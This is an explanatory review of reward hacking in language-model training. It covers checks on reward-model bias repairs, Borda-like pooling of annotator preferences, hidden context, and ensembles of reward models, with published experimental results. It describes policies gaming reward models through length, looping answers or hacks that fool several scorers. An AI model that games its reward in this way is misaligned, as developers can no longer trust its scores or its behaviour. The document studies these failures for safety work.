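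Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published works on removing biases and found none that reported this evidence. In five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another twelve showed that the trained policy had improved but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure the trained policy's true reward.

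In one of the repeated tests, a published correction for length left four of five reward models favouring shorter answers to the same prompt, three of them more strongly than they had favoured longer ones before. The average correlation between length and reward across all five fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but this figure is misleading because it pooled responses to different prompts.

The survey sets a strict standard for clean success, counting any shift towards another undesirable feature against a method. A developer might accept slightly more confident answers in return for a real improvement, so the survey does not show that most repairs fail. Nobody has a complete list of exploitable features, so even a method that passes is safe only with respect to the features its developers measured. The survey does undermine the practice of declaring a bias removed because it has disappeared from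 a test set. Duan and colleagues report a drop in length correlation measured on a test set, whereas Ono and colleagues scored what their trained policies wrote.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n sampling or a short stretch of training with the repaired reward model, starting from at least two different policies. They also recommend reporting length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness. Best-of-n sampling takes fairly little compute because it needs no training.

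## What goes wrong when many people's judgements are fitted with one score?

A pooled reward model can fail in two ways. It can wrongly predict what annotators would choose, as when one gave high scores to garbled summaries that people disliked. It can also match their choices as closely as a single score allows and still be a poor guide to what they want, because their choices conflict and a single score cannot match them all. Gao and colleagues' experiments tested only the first fault. More comparisons usually reduce that fault but not the second.

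### Fitting scores as a way of voting

If developers had unlimited comparisons of the responses to one prompt and could give each response any score, the Bradley–Terry fit would rank the responses by Borda score, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers a response to a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for preference data that mix different people or criteria. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to work that Ernst Zermelo published in 1929.

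The proof is short. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$, and let $z$ be a random draw from the responses that annotators compare. At the best fit, the slope of the average loss with respect to each score is zero. For response $y$, that slope is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z)) - P(y \succ z)\big]$$

Setting it to zero gives

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big]$$

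The fitted scores therefore reproduce each response's overall win rate, but not necessarily the result of each pairing. The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so the response with the higher Borda score always has the higher fitted score.

In the following example, three annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda score | Fitted score |
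|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 2 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | 20% | 0 |

A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, yet B gets the highest pooled score because all five annotators put it above C. B's score is 0.31 higher than A's, which implies that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do. These scores minimise the loss, and a million more votes in the same proportions would not change them.

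If we remove C, only the comparison between A and B remains. A wins it, and its fitted score is now 0.41 higher than B's, even though no annotator has changed their mind about A or B and none ever preferred C to B.

B may still be a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last, while two of the five annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues point out that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses over ones with narrower support. Critics say it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones that divide opinion. Developers can switch rules without meaning to. Many reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label before fitting, and according to Halpern and colleagues this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A wins both of its contests and comes first.

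Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that under Borda, annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of A's three supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall to 50% and A would win.

### Near-duplicate responses

A Borda score depends on the alternatives, so it also depends on how many versions of each the data contain. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which 40% of annotators rank three responses, from best to worst, X, Y, Z; 30% rank them Z, X, Y; and 30% rank them Y, Z, X. Each annotator occasionally chooses the response they like less, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

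| Responses compared | Borda score of X | Borda score of Y | Borda score of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 54% | 50% | 46% |
| X, Y, Z and a copy of Z | 51% | 55% | 47% |

Annotators prefer Y to Z 64% of the time but prefer X to Z only 45% of the time. Adding a second copy of Z therefore gives Y another comparison that it usually wins, and Y overtakes X.

A program can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect, and language models produce many of them. Language models also tend to take the same side on questions of value. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the survey choices of 15,000 people in five countries with the answers of 21 language models. People's preferences varied widely within every country, while the models' English answers clustered around secular values and self-expression. When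 a model wrote four responses to an everyday prompt, on average only 15% of these sets contained any response that leaned towards traditional values. Annotators who would prefer such a response can rarely choose it, so their preference hardly appears in the data. Asking a single model for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. They treat possible responses as points in a space and weight each sampled response by the share of that space nearer to it than to any other sample. If a paraphrase is added, it and the original split roughly the weight that the original had alone. They tested this on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the highest-scoring topic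 from romance to art under the standard fit, but barely moved the scores under the weighted fit.

They built this test to show the problem, and they say it does not indicate how often near-duplicates distort real reward models. The remedy also requires choosing how to measure the distance between two answers. A measure based on wording might treat "take the medicine" and "don't take the medicine" as near-duplicates.

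### Differences the data do not record

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that influences an annotator's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. One example is the annotator's identity. Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), contains about 169,000 comparisons by 115 annotators but does not record who made each one.

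Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that mentioning the grants reduces the benefit by 1 unit for each of 80% of users and increases it by 20 units for each of the other 20%. Mentioning them then adds 3.2 units of benefit per user on average, but most users prefer answers that leave them out, so the pooled reward model scores those answers higher. A policy that learned to omit the grants would raise its score while lowering the average benefit. If the designers wanted to maximise that benefit, this would be reward hacking even though the reward model predicted users' preferences perfectly.

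Nobody can detect the problem from the votes alone. Procaccia and colleagues construct two populations that produce identical data. In the first, everyone values one response 0.69 units above another and, under the Bradley–Terry model, chooses it two times in three. In one version of the second, half the people value it 6.91 units more and the other half value it 0.69 units less. Together they also choose it two times in three, but its average advantage is 3.11 units. A reward model trained on the choices cannot distinguish the two populations, however many comparisons it gets.

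Hidden context can also be the criterion annotators used. In the Anthropic dataset, annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, one on the harmlessness comparisons, and a third on both. They tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

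| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was less safe than the harmlessness model and less accurate on helpfulness than the helpfulness model. The two criteria conflict in a jailbreak, and the combined data does not show which should take priority.

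Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response, with a wider range where judgements conflict. When they scored responses by the bottom of the range, one version ranked the harmful answer higher for only 13.4% of jailbreaks, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. The method does not require data on which criterion each annotator used. The researchers tested only the reward models, however, and did not train a policy against them.

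### Reversing a unanimous preference

An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit always respects unanimity. If every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response does at least as well against every third response, so its Borda score is higher. Real reward models can't score each response independently, because they use the same parameters for all of them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this restriction can reverse a unanimous preference.

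They analyse linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of fixed features. Their proof uses six responses, but four are enough to show the effect. In the next table, the only features are formality and detail, both measured relative to response 3. Two thirds of the annotators value both features, but value detail twice as much as formality. The other third dislike formality and are indifferent to detail. Every annotator compares every pair of responses and always chooses the one they value more.

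| Response | Formality | Detail | Value to two thirds of annotators | Value to one third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers response 4 to response 3, but the fitted model scores response 4 lower. The best fit gives formality a weight of about one third and detail a weight of about one fifth, so response 4 loses more for being less formal than it gains for being more detailed. The two groups disagree about all five other pairs, and those disagreements almost entirely determine the weights. Responses 3 and 4 are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds very little to the loss.

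This is a fault of the first kind, because the model is wrong about what annotators chose. More votes on the same pairs would not correct it, but a more flexible model could. The error is also tiny. Even at $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.002 changes the odds between the two responses by only about 2%. Ge and colleagues' proof relies on near-copies too, so it shows that reversals can happen, but not that they are ever large.

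Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They treat each voter as a principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Unanimity is much more plausible among three principles than among a hundred people, and if the model reversed a unanimous choice, a response that was better by every principle would get a lower reward. They also prove that linear models respect unanimity under suitable assumptions if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in the feature space and the two responses are the same distance apart in every pair. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing which pairs annotators see. They could also change the fitting method. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in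 Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm for linear models that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the Bradley–Terry fit. None of these results covers a large reward model whose features change during training, so we don't know how often such a model reverses a unanimous choice.

### From a small gap to a large shift

Training can greatly increase the effect of a pooled score, because the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. In the voting example, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often.

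| Weight on the KL penalty | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 5% | 95% | under 0.1% |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.2% | 99.8% | under 0.1% |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy almost always gives B, although three of the five annotators prefer A. If C had never been among the responses, a policy that started with A and B equally likely would give A 98% of the time at the same $\beta$. Including C therefore switches the policy's usual response from A to B, even though the trained policy almost never gives C.

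Even when the pooled score favours the majority's choice, training can nearly eliminate the minority's. When A and B are the only choices, the policy matches the annotators' 60–40 split at $\beta = 1$ but turns it into 98–2 at $\beta = 0.1$. A 51–49 split also becomes 98–2 at $\beta = 0.01$.

A limit on KL divergence gives little protection here. Moving from equal shares to 95% B requires a divergence of only about 0.9, less than the 1.4 from picking the best of ten samples. Developers could stop training well before over-optimisation usually begins and still have a policy that doesn't reflect most annotators' judgements on this question.

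### When pooling works

Pooling is much easier to defend when annotators want roughly the same thing. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average value to annotators if individual departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Ordinary slips of judgement may well meet these requirements, but the Pell Grant example does not, because opinions about the grants vary far more than opinions about most other advice.

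How often annotators agree depends on the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Labellers agreed about 73% of the time in both *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. Annotators for the *RMB* benchmark (2024) agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. Agreement was highest, at 88.9%, in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where people judged whether a response broke a stated rule, which leaves less room for taste.

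We can't tell from an agreement rate why people disagree. We would see a rate of 73% if everyone shared the same preferences but each person picked the better response only 84% of the time, or if 84% of people firmly preferred one response and 16% firmly preferred the other.

Asking the same person twice helps to separate these explanations. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 59% when they had originally called one response only slightly better. People who contradict themselves this often will also contradict each other, even if they have the same values. The sample is small, and judging how a chatbot uses what it remembers about a person may be unusually hard. But *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) also reports significant disagreement between labellers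 who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent.

Annotators also disagree because their tastes differ. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers read samples of these disputes and found that more than three quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the sampled disputes in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other when sorting the disputes by cause.

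They also found that reward models rated one response above the other about as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, even after training on every individual vote. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, a widely used Skywork reward model gave the response it scored higher a 76% chance of winning on average, against 84% on pairs where annotators agreed. A model that fitted the votes well would have put the ties near 50%. Pooling already loses information about disagreement, so reward models used in practice can add false confidence to that problem, and training then amplifies both.

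Discarding the disputed comparisons may not help. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 case study of summarisation, found that reward models trained on comparisons with a range of agreement levels led to better summaries than those trained only on high-agreement ones. Combining votes also made labels better predictors of the researchers' judgements in OpenAI's summarisation project, where one labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time and the majority of three labellers did so 77% of the time. Agreement would rise whether the labellers differed through carelessness or taste, as long as the researchers' tastes were similar to the majority's.

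The strongest argument for pooling is that it provides more data. Anthropic's researchers found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons in their mixed dataset. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on a much larger dataset of about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using readers' votes as preferences. As the data grew, the models became steadily better at spotting answers that were wrong, incomplete or off topic. Larger models also improved on questions with a known correct answer, such as mathematics problems. On tests of subjective preference, more data brought no consistent improvement at any model size. The researchers attribute this partly to the models becoming more neutral about style as they grew, while some of the tests favoured longer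 or richer answers.

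## Why would several reward functions be harder to exploit than one?

A bad response can score well by exploiting a mistake in the reward model. If a developer scores each response with several reward models that make different mistakes, a bad response has to exploit mistakes in more of them at once. Amodei and colleagues briefly suggested this in 2016 as one of ten possible defences against reward hacking. The rewards could be different physical implementations of one function or different proxies for the same informal goal, and a designer could combine them by taking their average, minimum or quantiles. They also warned that some bad behaviour might affect all the rewards together.

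### What "several" can mean

Developers have since combined three sorts of reward, and a disagreement between scores means something different in each case.

| What the developer combines | Example | What a disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one reward model | Five networks trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds | At least one copy is wrong |
| Measures of different qualities | One score for correctness and another for brevity | The response is better in one respect than in the other |
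| Models of different people | One reward model for each group of annotators | The groups may want different things |

Averaging copies of a reward model can cancel their errors, so the statistical argument for combining rewards applies most directly to copies. Averaging scores for correctness and brevity sets a trade-off between those qualities, and averaging two groups' scores settles a conflict between people. Measures of different qualities can also help by covering something that a single reward leaves out. In the earlier example of a reward model that ignored warnings, a second reward, for warnings, would give the policy an incentive to keep them.

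Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine an assistant booking a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The flights range from nine hours for $1 to one hour for $9. Averaging a reward learned from her words with one learned from her purchases selects a five-hour flight for $2, which neither reward ranks first. At least one of the rewards is confidently wrong, but the conflict doesn't reveal which. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant consider a range of possible rewards and ask Alice. Their approach has trouble when both sources favour something undesirable, because giving more weight to agreement leaves less protection against a shared mistake.

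### Averaging out errors

Suppose $M$ reward models each measure quality with an error that averages zero and has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $c$. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $M^2$. There are $M$ variances of $s^2$ and $M(M-1)$ covariances of $cs^2$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{M s^2 + M(M-1)\,c\,s^2}{M^2} = s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{M}\right)$$

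More models shrink only the second term. However many the developer adds, the variance never falls below $cs^2$.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this variance to bound how much best-of-n sampling can exploit the errors. If the errors have light tails, the winning response's score exceeds its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the mean error. The table uses $s^2 = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$.

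| Reward models averaged | Error variance | Bound on average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3.7 |
| Five, independent errors | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Five, correlation 0.8 | 0.84 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

Five reward models with a pairwise correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab measured a panel of four real evaluators and found that it was worth about 1.5 independent ones.

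Researchers can't find the error shared by a panel of reward models by comparing the models' scores. If three models all give a response 3 points, its quality may be 3, or it may be 0 with every model 3 points too generous. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality. If that measure is another model whose errors are unrelated to the panel's, its errors look exactly like mistakes that the whole panel shares. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures with unrelated errors can remove this distortion. An exact answer-checker and a separate judge might qualify.

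The argument also applies to trained policies. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider reward models drawn independently from one training process, and a policy that exactly maximises their average score minus the KL penalty. As the ensemble grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would earn if trained on the average of all the models the process could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. The limit is the best policy possible at that penalty if the errors average out to zero, but if the process reliably teaches reward models to favour long answers, even a very large ensemble will train the policy to write them.

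Their guarantee is also weak when the KL penalty is small. The bound on the gap contains a factor that, for scores between −1 and 1, can reach 7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 5 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. The real gap may be far smaller than this worst case, but the theorem guarantees little for an ensemble of five when the penalty is small.

### Choosing an aggregation rule

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, combine the reward models' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for variance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also try the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. The next table applies four of these rules to invented scores from three reward models.

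| Response | Scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hack that fools one model | 5, 0, 0 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Hack that fools two models | 5, 5, 0 | 3.33 | 5 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Hack that fools all three | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Excellent answer that one model wrongly marks down | 4, 4, −2 | 2 | 4 | −2 | −0.83 |

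The hack that one model overrates beats the honest answer only under the mean, where one large overestimate can outweigh two accurate scores. The median is reliable unless a majority of the models are wrong. The minimum rejects a hack as long as one model scores it accurately. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean also rejects the hack that two models overrate, but by a narrow margin. No rule rejects the hack that all three overrate, and penalising disagreement doesn't help because the models agree.

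Cautious scoring can undervalue good answers. In the last row, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation both rank the excellent answer below the merely honest one because a single model is too harsh. The minimum is also less precise when no model has made a large error. With five independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1, the error variance is 0.20 for the mean, 0.29 for the median and 0.45 for the minimum. The minimum also lowers every score by about 1.2 points on average, but this is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking.

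Scoring each response by the minimum across reward models can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, because optimisation exploits overestimates much more than underestimates. This caution should therefore matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Under light optimisation the mean may well be better, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse than the other rules they tried.

Some of these rules also need the scores to share a scale and a zero point, which comparisons alone don't fix. One copy might score two responses 1 and 2 while another scores them 12 and 11. The minimum then always comes from the first copy, and the second has no influence. The mean doesn't have this problem, since adding 10 points to all of one copy's scores changes no ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues deal with differing zero points by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum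 of each pair's scores towards zero. The weight on the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues use also has to suit the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

### The objection that an aggregate is one reward function

Once a developer has fixed the reward models and the rule for combining their scores, the combination assigns one number to each response. It is therefore a single reward function, and the unhackability theorem applies to it however many models it includes.

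The usual answer is that a remedy only has to work for the policies that training is likely to reach, not for every conceivable policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest softer versions of their definition of hackability. One would ignore losses of true reward below some threshold, and another would weight each wrongly ordered pair of policies by the chance that training encounters it. An ensemble can do much better than a single model by such a standard and still be hackable under the strict definition.

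Suppose a developer has five reward models like the earlier one, each of which mistakenly adds 10 points to one response in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent. The median score is 10 points too high only if at least three models err on the same response, which happens about once in 100 million responses. The minimum is 10 points too high only if all five err, which happens about once in a million billion. Even the mean reduces a single 10-point error to 2 points. Hacks still exist under every rule, as the theorem implies, but picking the best of 1,000 responses would almost never find one whose median or minimum score is too high.

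These figures depend almost entirely on the models making their mistakes independently. If all five models share one mistake in ten, one response in 10,000 gets 10 undeserved points under every rule, and best-of-n sampling with a large $n$ will find such a response.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test than sampling because it changes which responses are common. Reward models whose errors look unrelated on the starting policy's responses may share errors on the responses that training makes more common. Afrin and Shihab's bounds extend to a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors remain centred on zero and equally well behaved given everything the search has already found. They note that this condition can fail when the policy is being trained.

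### The minimum of averages and the average minimum

The usual method takes the lowest score for each response, and training maximises the average of those minimums. A developer could instead average each reward model's scores over all the policy's responses and maximise the lowest of those averages, which can't be reduced to maximising a single reward function. The two objectives can favour completely different policies. In the next table, two reward models give an honest answer 1 point each, response P gets 5 from the first model and 0 from the second, and response Q gets 0 and 5.

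| Policy | Average from model 1 | Average from model 2 | Average of the minimums | Minimum of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always P | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Q | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| P half the time, Q half the time | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

No single reward for each response could produce the last column. Under any such reward, the mixed policy's value would be halfway between those of always giving P and always giving Q, which is 0 here. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward that depends only on the current situation and action can reproduce a ranking based on several average rewards only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. The minimum of the averages meets this condition only when one reward is never higher than the others for any policy. They compare their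 theorem to the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

The unhackability theorem compares pairs of reward functions, so it doesn't directly cover this objective, the minimum of the models' average scores, which can still be exploited. If the two models are copies, and P and Q are hacks that each fool one of them, a policy can score 2.5 by alternating between the hacks and never answering honestly. Taking the minimum for each response would prevent this, so it is the better guard against errors. But if the two models represent two groups of people, and each group values a different one of the responses, alternating gives both groups something they want half the time, so the minimum of the averages is better suited to sharing benefits between people.

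### Is a single number enough?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, a separate line of research, gives the policy a list of rewards instead of one. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed in 2021 that maximising a single numerical reward is enough to explain intelligence, and held that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defends the multi-objective approach, replying that weighted sums can't find every good compromise. Suppose one answer scores 10 for accuracy and 0 for brevity, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 for both. With any weights that add up to one, the third answer scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so the balanced answer never wins.

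This is a good argument against weighted sums but a weaker one against single numbers, because ranking responses by their minimum score favours the balanced answer and still uses one number per response. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, accept that non-linear formulas can help, but object that some of them can't give a reward until a task is over, which slows learning. This objection is weaker for chatbots, since a reward model normally scores only the finished response.

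Some goals can't be expressed as a single number. A designer might want a policy to put safety first and consider helpfulness only when two options are equally safe, so that no amount of helpfulness makes up for a loss of safety. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that a single reward can encode only goals without incomparability or incommensurability. Roughly, every pair of outcomes must have a ranking, and enough of one good must be able to make up for the loss of another. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) works out the full conditions under which one reward suffices, but it neither affirms nor rejects the hypothesis that one always does, which leaves open whether human values meet those conditions.

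Vamplew and colleagues expect several independently specified rewards to reduce the risk of getting the reward wrong. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that each objective can keep the others from being pursued too far. For instance, a reward for people's autonomy would penalise a policy that made them happy by confining them in comfort. This works only if the designer thought to include autonomy and the policy can't earn that reward without respecting it. Neither essay tests the claim on language models.

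A commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues objected that a formula applied to a list of scores is just a more complicated single objective. The same objection applies to ensembles. Smith and colleagues replied that their method combines the values when the policy chooses an action, not while it learns them. The commenter did see advantages in keeping the scores separate, because people can inspect them and change the formula while the system is running. Inspection could expose a hack that raises one score while the others stall, but not one that raises them all.

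Smith and colleagues acknowledge that when objectives are kept separate, one measured in larger numbers can dominate the rest, and that having more objectives may make a policy's behaviour harder to predict. With enough objectives and a cautious enough rule, a policy might never act, because every option scores badly on at least one of them.

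## Do ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking in experiments?

In most published experiments, ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't prevent it. Two papers from late 2023 tested ensembles on language models and reached different conclusions. Coste and colleagues concluded that combining the members' scores conservatively practically eliminates over-optimisation under best-of-n sampling. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even their most varied ensembles didn't prevent hacks that all the members rewarded. The papers differ mainly in how likely the members were to make the same mistakes.

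### Ensembles trained on synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' gold-model method with openly available models. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold reward model, which was trained on human preferences, had 7 billion. The dataset had 46,000 comparisons. In one version, the researchers reversed a quarter of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

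Each ensemble had five reward models built on the same pretrained network and trained on the same comparisons. Only the random seed differed, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the final scoring layer. The researchers optimised against the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a variance penalty, and compared the results with optimising against each model alone.

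Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules for combining the reward models' scores beat the average single model. With 44-million-parameter reward models, the gain in final gold score was about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the mean still led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but the two more cautious rules did not.

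Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a weight of 0.2, which removed much of the improvement.

The next table shows how often, with noisy labels, the final responses beat those obtained with a single reward model of the same size, according to the gold model. A rate of 50% would mean no advantage.

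| Reward model size and method | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-n | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| 7 million, reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 44 million, best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 44 million, reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-n | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion, reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

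The improvement looks smaller as a win rate than as a percentage gain in score. For the 44-million-parameter models under best-of-n, the 75% gain in score corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons. The percentage gain depends on where the researchers set zero on the score scale, which doesn't affect the win rate.

The spread of the ensemble's scores helps to explain why caution helped in reinforcement learning. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it was trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses that some members scored much higher than others.

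A developer could not have avoided over-optimisation by choosing the best single model in advance. Only one of the five 44-million-parameter models did not over-optimise under best-of-n, and it had the highest loss on held-out comparisons.

Sample answers show both the benefit and its limits. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeated that the airport "is a major hub for a variety of airlines" until it reached the length limit. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a much shorter answer, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. A reward model with 44 million parameters has little ability to detect such errors, and an ensemble of five is no better at it.

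### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether it matters how the members of an ensemble come to differ. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of web text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each network as a reward model five times, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task at each size.

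The experiments covered three tasks. Two used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for helpful replies in conversation. In the third, the policy summarised news articles, and the reward model scored each summary for consistency with its article.

The 25 models performed about equally well on held-out data from each task, but they often disagreed about which response was best. The 3-billion-parameter models predicted people's choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained network and 26% of the time if they did not.

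The reward models also scored the chosen summaries differently. Picking the best of 64 summaries raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 on the reward model used to pick them. Other reward models built on the same pretrained network scored those summaries 2.63 on average, and models built on different pretrained networks scored them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one pretrained network and its fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's responses diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

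To test whether ensembles could use this disagreement, the researchers built some from five reward models that shared a pretrained network and others from five that did not. The table shows how often the summary with the highest mean score out of 64 beat a summary from the starting policy, as scored by a larger T5 reward model.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Five with shared pretraining | Five with separate pretraining |
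|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining at least doubled the ensemble's benefit at every size. The differences were smaller for conversation, where the win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6% with 3-billion-parameter models and 32 replies to choose from.

Model size mattered more than either kind of ensemble, however. On summaries, five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model, despite having more parameters in total. On conversation, the same kind of ensemble did slightly better than the larger single model, by 79.2% to 77.9%. A developer with a fixed budget for scoring might therefore do equally well by training one bigger reward model, without having to pretrain five networks.

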